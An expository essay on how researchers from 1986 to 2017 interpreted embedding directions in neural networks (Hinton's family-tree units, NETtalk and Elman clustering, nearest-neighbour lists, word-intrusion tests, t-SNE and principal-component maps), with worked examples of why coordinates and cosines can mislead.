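# Early informal methods for interpreting directions in neural network embeddings

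## Embeddings, directions and what it means to interpret one

A neural network turns each item it handles, such as a word or an image, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and computes with it. Word embeddings usually contain tens or hundreds of numbers. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. Training adjusts them to make the network better at its task, and people have to work out afterwards what they mean, if anything.

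From about 1986 to 2017, researchers interpreted directions in neural network embeddings mostly by inspection. They drew diagrams of a network's internal units, listed the words whose embeddings lay nearest to one another, added and subtracted word vectors, collected the images that activated a unit most, and did arithmetic on the internal vectors of networks that generate faces. These methods produced labels like "gender direction", which sound like findings and are easy to repeat. How much such a label claims, and how much of that claim a few examples can support, depends on some basic geometry.

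### Scoring a word on a direction

In a made-up example, three words have embeddings of two numbers each: aunt is (3, 4), uncle is (4, 3) and table is (16, −12). The dot product of two embeddings multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. For aunt and uncle it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. For uncle and table it is 4×16 + 3×(−12) = 28, so by this measure uncle is closer to table than to aunt. This happens because table's vector has length 20 (the square root of 16² + 12²), while the other two have length 5. Cosine similarity corrects for length by dividing the dot product by the product of the two lengths. Aunt and uncle get 24/25 = 0.96, and uncle and table get 28/100 = 0.28. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles, as aunt and table are here.

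A direction is a vector of length 1, and an item's score on it is the dot product of the item's embedding with that vector. The usual way to get a direction with a meaning is to subtract one embedding from another. Aunt minus uncle is (−1, 1), which becomes about (−0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. Aunt scores 0.71 on this direction and uncle scores −0.71, which fits the name "gender direction", but table scores −19.8, which would make it far more masculine than uncle. Scaling all the word embeddings to length 1 first doesn't help much, because table still scores −0.99 and uncle −0.14.

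### Why a single coordinate of a word vector means little

Given that uncle is (4, 3), it is tempting to ask what the 4 means. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a short argument against asking. The next layer of a network multiplies the embedding x by a grid of weights W. Choose any invertible matrix M, meaning any linear transformation that another one can undo, such as a rotation or a stretch. Multiply every embedding by M, and multiply the next layer's weights by its inverse:

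$$(W M^{-1})(M x) = W x$$

The next layer receives exactly what it received before, so the network behaves identically, even though every coordinate of every embedding may have changed. The table below shows the embeddings of the three words under two choices of M, a rotation by about 53 degrees and a stretch that triples the first coordinate. In this example, the next layer is a single unit with weights (2, 1).

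| | Original | Rotated | First coordinate tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| aunt | (3, 4) | (−1.4, 4.8) | (9, 4) |
| uncle | (4, 3) | (0, 5) | (12, 3) |
| table | (16, −12) | (19.2, 5.6) | (48, −12) |
| Weights of the next unit | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) | (0.67, 1) |
| Its input for aunt, uncle, table | 10, 11, 20 | 10, 11, 20 | 10, 11, 20 |
| Cosine of aunt and uncle | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cosine of uncle and table | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

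Uncle's 4 becomes 0 in one version and 12 in the other, yet all three versions of the network behave identically.

Real word vectors have this freedom too. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that the objectives of three standard methods (latent semantic analysis, word2vec and GloVe) depend on the word vectors only through their product with a second set of vectors, for contexts. Any invertible M therefore turns one optimal solution into another. In practice, the solution a model reaches depends on chance in training. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, trained the same model twice on the Russian Wikipedia and collected the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest on each coordinate. The raw coordinates of the two runs had few of these words in common. After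 Zobnin rotated both models to their principal axes, the directions along which the word vectors vary most, the overlap was much larger, at least for the leading axes. However, rotation can't make the coordinates more interpretable overall by Zobnin's measure, which scores a coordinate highly when similar words have similar values on it. The total score over all coordinates is the same under every rotation, so making some coordinates easier to interpret makes others harder.

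Cosines are more stable than coordinates. Rotation and uniform scaling leave them unchanged, but the tripling shown in the last column alters them enough to make uncle and table look like near-synonyms. Carrington and colleagues count d(d+1)/2 − 1 independent ways to change the vectors in a d-dimensional space that alter the cosines without affecting the training objective. For 300 dimensions, that is 45,149. How much of this freedom remains depends on the details of training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analyzed simple linear models of the kind recommender systems use. With one common penalty on large numbers, and as many dimensions as items, an equally good solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. With another common penalty, the cosines are unique.

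In large language models, fewer changes of coordinates leave the output the same. Many of these models repeatedly divide their internal vector by its length, an operation called RMSNorm, which is compatible with rotating the vector but not with stretching it unevenly. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated the internal vectors of Meta's LLaMA-2 models and adjusted the weights to match, and the output stayed the same. The rotation was meant to help compress the models. A few coordinates take extremely large values, which makes it hard to store the numbers in 4 bits each, and a rotation spreads the large values out.

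Those few extreme coordinates are puzzling given the rotation argument, since arbitrary coordinates should all look alike. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attributed them to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its steps separately for each coordinate. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes a thought experiment in which someone rotates a network's parameters, trains it, and then undoes the rotation. Plain gradient descent yields the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam yields a different one. The training procedure can therefore favour some coordinates even though the network's design favours none, but an unusually large coordinate isn't necessarily meaningful.

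The argument fails wherever a network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Suppose the function sets negative numbers to zero. The original vector for "aunt", (3, 4), is unchanged, but the rotated one, (−1.4, 4.8), becomes (0, 4.8), and no change to the later weights can recover the lost number. Elhage, Hume and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for its coordinates. Many layers of image classifiers have a privileged basis, so it makes sense to ask what one of their units responds to, though the answer may not be simple.

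For word embeddings, people have to find directions by other means, most obviously by subtraction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, stress that a difference between two embeddings and a set of weights that reads embeddings are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Under M, the difference is multiplied by M and the weights by its inverse. Scoring words on a difference vector uses the difference as if it were a set of weights. After the tripling, aunt minus uncle becomes (−3, 1), and aunt's score on that direction changes from 0.71 to −7.3. Aunt still scores above uncle, but the sign of a score is no longer meaningful.

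Yao and colleagues conclude that a quantity which changes under such a change of coordinates is a property of one way of writing the model down rather than of the model itself. They accept the objection that training produces one particular set of numbers, whose geometry is a fact about that network, but say that anyone who wants a more general conclusion must show that the geometry recurs across training runs, which few studies do. That seems right, and the check takes little compute for a direction in a single set of word vectors.

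### What a label such as "gender direction" claims

Someone who says that an embedding space has a gender direction may be claiming any of three things:

- *Coverage*: items with the property score high on the direction.
- *Selectivity*: the direction captures that property and little else.
- *Use*: the network's later computation depends on the score.

The toy direction above has coverage of its two gendered words but lacks selectivity, because "table" lands at one end of it. Reading the list of top scorers is a poor way to catch such failures. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds only to the dogs and the cat. Someone looking at those three images could call the unit "pet" or "animal", since both names fit. Yet "animal" fails on coverage, because half of the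 animals leave the unit inactive, and "dog" fails on selectivity, because the cat also activates it. Only "pet" passes on both counts, and finding that out requires looking at the images that did not activate the unit as well as those that did. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, showing people the top images and asking whether the name fits is perhaps the most common way to evaluate names for units.

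A list of examples cannot show whether the network uses a direction. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the network. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard procedure, due to Elazar and colleagues. They trained a probe (a simple linear classifier that predicts a property from the internal vector), removed the direction the probe found, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

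A direction can reveal a concept accurately but have little effect on the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of whether four language models encode which category a thing belongs to. Accuracy at reading the category from the internal vectors ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. The score for changing the model's word predictions by editing along the same directions was mostly between 0.35 and 0.7, and Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy but a low editing score. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a stronger result, that in two families of models the circuits that encode a concept and the circuits that generate text did not overlap causally.

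In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review a similar three-way split for the hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions. They also show that the same feature name can mean different things. One study of "gender" in a language model examined whether masculine nouns such as king turn into feminine counterparts such as queen, while another examined gender bias in sentences about a nurse. Evidence for a gender direction in one sense is not evidence for one in the other. Lee and colleagues want every such claim to specify the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset, but hardly any of the early labels specified all four.

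### Informal reading and feature visualisation

Most of the work from 1986 to 2017 was informal in the sense that a person read a few outputs and named the direction, usually with no control condition. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) is an example of a modern controlled test. It examined whether language models encode which of two events causes the other. The researchers paired each question with its reversal, kept both members of a pair together in either the training or the test data, and fitted a probe. They repeated the fit with shuffled labels to measure how well the probe does when there is nothing to find. Then they projected the direction out of the model's internal vector to test what the direction did there.

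In an informal reading, a person does the job of the probe, and there is no control like the shuffled labels. If someone reads ten words at one end of a direction and calls it "royalty", we can't tell how readily they would have named ten words from an arbitrary direction. But reading a list can reveal a property that nobody had in mind, while a probe needs labels and so can only find properties that somebody already thought of.

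Feature visualisation, which grew up over the same years, attacks a different weakness. It does not search a dataset for inputs that activate a unit. It synthesises one by optimisation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the technique as "activation maximization". They had first considered simply collecting the images with the highest activation, and saw two problems: it is unclear how many images to keep and how to combine them, and inspection doesn't easily reveal which part of an image mattered. So they searched all images of a fixed size ρ (the length of the vector of pixel values) for the one that maximises the activation h of a chosen unit:

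$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert = \rho} h(x)$$

The search starts from random pixels, computes which small change to each pixel would raise the activation, makes those changes, rescales the image, and repeats until the activation stops rising. Erhan and colleagues ran it on networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern.

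Chris Olah and colleagues made the approach systematic in *Feature Visualization* (2017). Their main argument was that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. Without constraints, the search produces noise that strongly activates the unit but looks like nothing recognisable, so researchers must choose constraints, and strong ones can bring the misleading correlations back. A single image can also mislead. For one unit in the image classifier GoogLeNet, the optimised image suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated several differing images, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be a better description. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. A person still had to name what the unit responded to, but had more evidence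 to check the name against.

Feature visualisation developed alongside informal reading rather than succeeding it. Erhan and colleagues' report came out in June 2009, four years before word2vec, and researchers continued to use both approaches. The software that accompanied *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) included one tool of each kind. One displays a network's activations live while the user feeds it images or a webcam stream, and the other synthesises images by optimisation.

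## Hidden units in small networks, 1986 to 1991

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, interpreted the internal units of a network with 576 connections, few enough to print. He wanted to show that a network can learn a useful code for a set of concepts without a researcher designing it. The concepts were 24 people in two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each family spans three generations, and the two family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart.

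### The family-tree network

The network had to answer questions such as "who is Colin's aunt?". Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece) give 104 questions that have an answer. Some have two answers. Colin, for example, has two aunts, and the network had to name both.

Each person has one input unit, and so does each relation. To ask about Colin's aunt, Hinton set the units for "Colin" and "aunt" to 1 and all other inputs to 0. This encoding doesn't show that Colin is English or that he belongs to the youngest generation, since the input patterns for any two people differ equally. The 24 person units feed a layer of six units, and the 12 relation units feed another six. Two more layers, of 12 and 6 units, lead to 24 output units, one for each person. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" because the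 task doesn't specify their values.

The later layers receive information about Colin only through the first six units, so the values of those units are Colin's embedding. Six units are too few to give each of the 24 people a separate one. A code that groups people by what they have in common makes the questions easier to answer.

Hinton trained the network with back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* using the same example. The procedure works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change to each weight would change the error, then adjusts every weight to reduce the error. Hinton kept back four of the 104 questions as a test. After 1,500 passes through the other 100, the network answered all 100 correctly.

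### Reading black and white squares

Only one person unit is active at a time. The total input to a hidden unit is therefore just the weight from that person's unit, plus a constant if the unit has one. Leaving out the constant, the response of unit j to person p is

$$y_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_{jp}}}$$

where w is the weight from p to j. A picture of the 24 weights into a unit thus shows how the unit responds to every person there is. Hinton drew each weight as a rectangle, white for positive and black for negative, with an area that gave its size. He put the English people in one row and their Italian counterparts directly beneath.

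In this layout, a unit that ignores nationality has two rows that look the same, and most of the six units were like this. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 tracked generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and unit 6 tracked the branch of the family. Hinton did not name the other three.

No unit encoded the sex of the person in the question, which at first surprised Hinton. He reasoned that this information was redundant because each relation already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman). One of the six relation units was entirely devoted to the sex of the answer. His informal reading of the units also led to a testable prediction, that adding a relation such as "spouse" would create more pressure to encode the sex of the person in the question.

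Unlike the lists of top-scoring items that later became common, the diagram shows all 24 people, including those who break the pattern, so anyone can check both the coverage and the selectivity of a name. Hinton also suggested listing the people who activate a unit and treating the unit as a way of dividing everyone into two groups, instead of giving it a name such as "old".

The test on the four held-out questions gave evidence, which the diagram cannot, that the later layers use these distinctions as the names suggest. Hinton ran the experiment twice from different random weights, and the network got four right in one run and three in the other. Seven out of eight is far better than guessing among 24 people. Simple association can't explain the result either, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the right answer in training. In every test case Hinton displayed,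 the output unit for the right answer's counterpart in the other family was also slightly active, which fits a code that the two families largely share.

So the network had learned something general about families, but this doesn't show that the three named units were responsible. In their caption, Rumelhart and colleagues write that the network generalises correctly to the four held-out cases "because" the hidden features capture the structure of the task, and they omit the run that produced a mistake. Neither paper reports disabling the generation unit to see which answers fail, or training on one family alone to see whether the second helps. The names came from one person's interpretation of one trained network, and Hinton doesn't say whether the other run produced similar units.

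Hinton had also made the weights easier to read on purpose. After every update he shrank each weight by 0.2%, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. This had a side effect. Shrinking in this way penalises the sum of the squared weights, and two weights of half the size cost less than one full-sized weight:

$$(0.5w)^2 + (0.5w)^2 = 0.5w^2 < w^2$$

As a result, even in this tiny network, two units sometimes developed nearly the same weights and represented the same feature.

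### Clustering the states of NETtalk

NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, had 18,629 weights, so printing them was no longer much help. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described it in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. The network received seven letters at a time and had to produce the sound of the middle one. About a fifth of its 80 hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few units were easy to name, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity.

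Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked at all 80 hidden units together. They took each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as c pronounced as k, and averaged the units' values over every case of that pairing in the training words. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which starts with every vector in its own group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until one group is left. The order of the merges forms a tree.

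The top split in the tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Below it, the vowels grouped mainly by letter, and the consonants more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks started from different random weights. They could not find units in different networks that did the same job, and the final weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from details. The tree depends only on distances between states, which a rotation would not change, so it can match across networks even when no single unit does. This is stronger evidence of a stable structure than Hinton had for his units.

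The NETtalk clustering is weaker evidence about where the structure came from. Clustering produces a tree from any set of points, even random ones, so the evidence lies in which items it groups together. The training targets also contributed to the main split, between vowels and consonants. NETtalk's output units stood for properties of speech sounds, such as voicing and vowel height, so the targets for different vowels were already similar.

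Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, removed that help by training a version with a separate output unit for each sound. Vowels and consonants still separated almost perfectly. The vowels now seemed to be arranged by how high and how far forward the tongue is when a speaker produces them. Rosenberg summarised the hidden states of ten vowels with three factors and used these to predict textbook values for tongue height and forward position. The correlation was 0.96 for both, although a good fit is easier to get with three predictors and only ten vowels.

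The network's apparent map of the mouth was mostly already present in English spelling. Rosenberg checked the dictionary that supplied the training words, counted how often each vowel sound goes with each letter, and ran a similar analysis on the percentages without using the network. These percentages predicted tongue position with a correlation of 0.95 and height with 0.79. English spells similar vowels in similar ways. The vowels of "boot" and "book", for instance, almost always go with o or u. The network may have added some information about height, which Rosenberg thought might depend on several letters at once.

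Few of the early interpretations were checked this well. The comparison is also a reason to be cautious about the details of such trees, because the two NETtalk analyses were nearly opposite below the top split. The first grouped vowels by letter and consonants more by sound, while Rosenberg's grouped vowels by sound and consonants mostly by letter. The networks, the items averaged and the distance measure all differed, so it is hard to say which caused the disagreement.

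### Elman's trees and trajectories

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, applied clustering to a network that reads words in order and predicts the next one. After each word, the network feeds its 150 hidden values back in with the next word, so its state depends on what came before. Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, using templates such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food. As in the family network, each word had its own input unit, and nothing marked it as a noun or a verb.

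After training, Elman averaged the hidden states for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages. The resulting tree separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided by whether they take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small.

The data don't fully support the names given to these groups. The "large animals" include the dragon and the monster, which Elman's sentence generator classed as aggressors. The network had no information about size or aggression, only about which words follow which, so "large animals", "aggressors" and "things that smash plates" fit that branch about equally well. Elman repeated a colleague's joke that the network's task was like learning a language by listening to the radio, and accepted that the network had no access to what the categories mean.

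Tony Plate raised a more serious objection, which Elman printed in a footnote. The state after a word depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words, so their average states could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. To check this, Elman clustered all of the roughly 27,500 individual states instead of the averages. The tree was the same, and no occurrence of a word was in another word's branch.

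That helps, but another of Elman's experiments suggests that Plate was partly right. Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran new sentences through the network without further training. Zog took man's place in the tree. Since the network had no trained weights for zog, this position must have come from the preceding words. Elman compared this to how people guess the meaning of a new word from context. It also means that context alone can put a word in the right branch. But a trained network was representing that context, so the experiment doesn't show that the tree would appear without training. The natural control would have been to run the same analysis on an untrained network.

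Elman also looked at individual occurrences of "boy" and "girl". In the tree, the branches for both words tended to divide in the same way, separating occurrences at the start of a sentence from those at the end. He concluded that two occurrences of John are related in space in the same way as the corresponding occurrences of Mary, which is close to the idea behind later word arithmetic. A tree can't establish this, because it shows the distance between states but not the direction in which they differ.

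In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) introduced the analysis of directions. His network had 70 hidden units and read sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". It failed to learn when Elman gave it the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple ones. He then found the principal components of its hidden states, which are axes numbered from the most variation to the least, and plotted the state's position along chosen components after each word.

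The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the two paths stayed apart through the relative clause and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number was no longer needed. This timing is more convincing evidence that the component tracked number than a static cluster would be. Components 1 and 3 separated verbs by whether they take an object. On components 1 and 11, a relative clause followed the same path as a simple sentence but shifted to one side, and each deeper clause shifted it again. The pattern broke down after about three levels.

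These plots show how the network's state changes as it reads a sentence, which trees do not, but the researcher has to choose which components to plot. Seventy components make 2,415 possible pairs, and Elman showed the ones that looked meaningful, for a handful of sentences. The states vary more along ten other components than along component 11. Elman also did not shift a state along component 2 to see whether the predicted verb changed from singular to plural.

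Structure in the space can also be irrelevant to the output. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained the same kind of network on strings from a small artificial grammar. They found by clustering that its states carried information about the whole path through the grammar. Elman reports that in later work by the same researchers, the states kept details of the path that made no difference to the task.

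### Units or the space

By 1991 these researchers differed on whether meaning belongs to single units or to several units together. The simplest scheme, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call local in *Distributed Representations*, has one unit for each thing represented. The family network isn't local, since each person is a pattern over six units, but its features nearly are, since generation and nationality each have their own unit. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the stable properties of a network belong to groups of units. Elman went further and wrote that only the whole pattern is meaningful, and that a single unit "may be uninterpretable in isolation". In his 1991 article, "distributed" means partly that the interesting dimensions cut across the units.

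Part of the disagreement is about the word "distributed". It can mean that a person is represented by several features, each with its own unit, or that several features overlap in the same units. Later researchers called these composition and superposition. The rest of the disagreement is empirical. These hidden units form a privileged basis, so they could carry separate meanings, but they don't have to. Researchers failed to match units across NETtalk runs, which is evidence against looking for what networks have in common in their individual units. A unit in one particular network could still mean something, as NETtalk's vowel unit seems to. Testing whether units are special would require comparing them with arbitrary combinations of the same units, as researchers later did with image classifiers.

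## Nearest-neighbour lists and two-dimensional maps of word vectors

Elman's tree showed all 29 words in his vocabulary. With 30,000 words, researchers usually look at a small part of the space at a time. They pick a word, calculate the cosine similarity between its vector and every other word's, sort the vocabulary by the result and read the first ten words. They can also start with a direction instead of a word and list the words whose vectors point most nearly the same way. The procedure takes seconds and needs no labels.

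### From document search to tables of neighbours

The ranking step comes from document search. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) wanted a search for "look-up" to find documents that use "access" or "retrieval" instead. They counted how often each word occurs in each document. Then they used singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique, to replace the counts with a vector of about 100 numbers for each word and each document, preserving as much of the counts as possible. The system represents a query as the average of its words' vectors and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosines with it.

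Their worked example uses 12 words and nine titles of technical memos, five about human-computer interaction and four about graph theory. Two numbers per item are enough to place the query "human computer interaction" close to all five relevant titles, although two of them share no word with it. "Human" and "user" never occur in the same title, so their rows of counts have a cosine of 0. But both occur alongside "system", "computer" and "interface", and in the two-dimensional version their cosine is about 0.89. The nearest word to "human", with a cosine of almost 1, is "EPS", the name of a computer system, which shows that neighbours occur in similar contexts but don't have to be similar in meaning.

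On 1,033 medical abstracts, the method had an average precision (the share of returned documents that are relevant) of 0.51, against 0.45 for plain word matching. On 1,460 information-science abstracts, both scored 0.11. Deerwester and colleagues did not try to interpret the 100 dimensions, and they weren't sure that cosine was the best measure of similarity. They also pointed out that the method gives each word a single point, so a word with several meanings, like "bank", is placed at a weighted average of them, which may not be close to any of them.

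Collobert and Weston (2008) used neighbour lists in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* to show what a neural network had learned. They trained the network to distinguish real 11-word passages of Wikipedia from copies in which a random word replaced the middle one. In the process, it learned a vector of 50 numbers for each of 30,000 words. They printed the ten nearest neighbours of five words, and the table gives the first five neighbours for four of those words.

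| Word | Frequency rank | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| france | 454 | spain, italy, russia, poland, england |
| xbox | 6,909 | playstation, dreamcast, psNUMBER, snes, wii |
| reddish | 11,724 | yellowish, greenish, brownish, bluish, creamy |
| scratched | 29,869 | smashed, ripped, brushed, hurled, grabbed |

"psNUMBER" appears because Collobert and Weston replaced every numeral with a marker. They sorted neighbours by straight-line distance, which can give a different order from cosine similarity unless all vectors have the same length.

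The lists are impressive, especially for a word as rare as "scratched", but the list for that word would fit "past-tense verbs", "damage" or "rough handling" about equally well. Heimerl and Gleicher (2018), in *Interactive Analysis of Word Vector Embeddings*, note that words may be close because they have similar meanings or because they play similar grammatical roles. Collobert and Weston called the embedding "extremely good" based on this table. Their better evidence was a separate test in which the network labelled who did what to whom in a sentence. Training it on the Wikipedia task as well cut its error rate from 17.3% to 14.3%. This shows that the vectors are useful, but not what any particular neighbour means.

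Reading lists of a word's nearest neighbours soon became routine. Heimerl and Gleicher surveyed 111 papers, mostly about word embeddings, and found seven tasks that researchers use the vectors for. One is viewing a word's neighbours, which the researchers often present as a qualitative check on the whole space.

### Reading one coordinate, and the word-intrusion test

A variant is to sort the vocabulary by a single coordinate and read the words at the top. This can fail badly even when the vectors' neighbour lists look excellent. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, built word vectors from a large collection of web pages by singular value decomposition. The nearest neighbours of "pear" were mango, plum, cranberry, blueberry and melon. But on the coordinate where "pear" had its largest value, the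 top words were action, records, government, record and search.

The rotation argument explains how both can be true. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate. The toy vectors for aunt and uncle, scaled to length 1, are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. After the rotation they are (−0.28, 0.96) and (0, 1), and the cosine is 0 + 0.96. The two words are exactly as close as before, but the second coordinate seems to account for all of their similarity. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) use this freedom to choose axes by first transforming the embeddings with independent component analysis, which looks for axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible. Most values on these axes are close to zero, so a few terms make up most of a cosine,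 and the top words on the axes for those terms suggest what the two words have in common.

Whether a list of top words seems coherent depends partly on the reader's imagination. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) measured this coherence for topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of "topics" and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. For each topic, they took the five most probable words and added an intruder, a word improbable in this topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked eight paid workers to pick the one that didn't belong. In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, almost everyone picks "apple". If the five words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and on average one guess in six will be right.

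In one topic from *New York Times* articles, the model's own top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder. An analyst who read the list without this test could easily have called the topic "politics" and overlooked "taxis".

Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of model with 50, 100 and 150 topics on two collections of articles. The model that was generally best at predicting the words of new documents had the least coherent topics. Workers also did somewhat worse when the words shown had many dictionary senses (a correlation of −0.24), which fits Deerwester and colleagues' worry about "bank".

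Murphy and colleagues applied the test to word vectors. They compared coordinates from singular value decomposition with those from a form of sparse coding, which describes each word by positive amounts of a few components. Three workers judged each set, and the majority answer counted. The table shows how often that answer was the intruder. Researchers later named the atoms of other sparse codes by reading their top words too.

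| Number of coordinates | Singular value decomposition | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 72% |
| 300 | 46% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 86% |

Guessing would succeed in at most 17% of sets, so even the ordinary coordinates had some readable meaning. This is not very surprising, because singular value decomposition chooses its axes in order of how much of the data they account for. At their best, both kinds of vector did about equally well on tests of word similarity, so making the coordinates more readable didn't make the neighbours worse. However, the more readable vectors needed at least 1,000 coordinates, compared with 200 to 300 for the ordinary ones.

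The test checks only part of what someone claims by naming a coordinate. With 1,000 sparse coordinates, the average coordinate is active for 1,818 words, and the workers saw five of them. Finding the intruder shows that the five words have something in common, but the workers never had to say what it was. Some intruders are also easy to spot by grammar alone. In one of Murphy and colleagues' examples, bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet, the intruder "quickly" is the only adverb. Chang and colleagues had told their workers to attend to meaning and ignore grammar, but Murphy and colleagues don't report such an instruction.

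### What a t-SNE map preserves

Lists show one neighbourhood at a time. To see thousands of words at once, researchers draw a map, most often with t-SNE, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. It first converts the distances between words into probabilities. For each pair of words, p is high if they are close neighbours in the original space and almost zero otherwise. The method then places the words on a plane, calculates a similar probability q for each pair from their distance on the plane, and moves the words around to reduce the mismatch:

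$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Separating two real neighbours adds a large term to the sum, because p is large and q becomes small. If two words aren't neighbours, p is nearly zero and so is their term, whether the map puts them ten centimetres apart or thirty. Distances between clusters therefore mean little. The sizes of clusters are also unreliable, because the method sets a different neighbourhood radius for each word, small where words are crowded and large where they are sparse. Rotating or reflecting the map changes none of the q values, so the axes have no meaning.

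The map doesn't preserve offsets either. If aunt minus uncle and niece minus nephew are exactly parallel in the original space, but the two pairs belong to different neighbourhoods, drawing them parallel in the map does not improve the sum.

Chris Olah's *Visualizing Representations* (2015) uses such maps to look inside networks. Its map of word vectors has separate regions for cities, food, body parts, feelings and relatives. Olah warns that the only really meaningful thing in such a plot is which points are close together. He also thinks a plot of unlabelled dots is nearly useless, so his maps let the reader colour the dots by category or point at a dot to see its word.

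Olah's most informative map came from a network that translates English into French by first compressing the English sentence into one vector. He expected the vector to reflect the whole sentence, but the map grouped sentences mainly by their first word. He suggested that this was because the network was about to produce the first French word, so it most needed information about the first English word. He didn't test this explanation. The main argument for looking at maps is that they can lead people to questions they hadn't thought to ask, as this one did for Olah.

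Readers can mistake features of the map for features of the embedding. Liu, Bremer and colleagues (2017) report in *Visual Exploration of Semantic Relationships in Neural Word Embeddings* that language researchers who see a word far from its expected group tend to suspect noise in the embedding, when distortion in the map is the more likely cause. They built a tool that colours each word by how well the map preserves its original neighbours. On a map of more than 900 words, nouns formed compact groups, while a region of verbs, adverbs and adjectives was badly distorted. Without the colours, readers could not have told which regions were reliable.

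### When a principal-component plot shows parallel offsets

Researchers need a map that keeps parallel lines parallel to display offsets, so they usually plot words on the first two principal components of the word vectors. These plots, with a line joining each singular to its plural or each country to its capital, are the standard way to illustrate that word vectors encode relations as directions.

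Such a plot can hide a perfectly regular relation. Suppose every singular noun is at m − δ/2 and its plural at m + δ/2, where m differs from noun to noun and δ is always the same. If the nouns' positions m don't vary along δ, the covariance matrix, which records how much the words vary in each direction, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(m) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\delta\delta^{\top}$$

The relation contributes a variance of ‖δ‖²/4, which is 1 if δ has length 2. If the nouns themselves have a variance of 4 along one axis and 3 along another, the plot shows those two axes and leaves out δ, so every plural appears at the same point as its singular.

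Liu and colleagues plotted GloVe vectors for singular and plural nouns using principal components. The plot separated animals, fruits and other things, but showed no common direction from singular to plural. They then used the singular and plural labels to choose better axes. For the horizontal axis, they trained a linear classifier to separate singulars from plurals and took the direction it used. For the vertical axis, they took the direction of greatest variation within one of the two groups. In the new plot, the lines joining each singular to its plural were roughly parallel.

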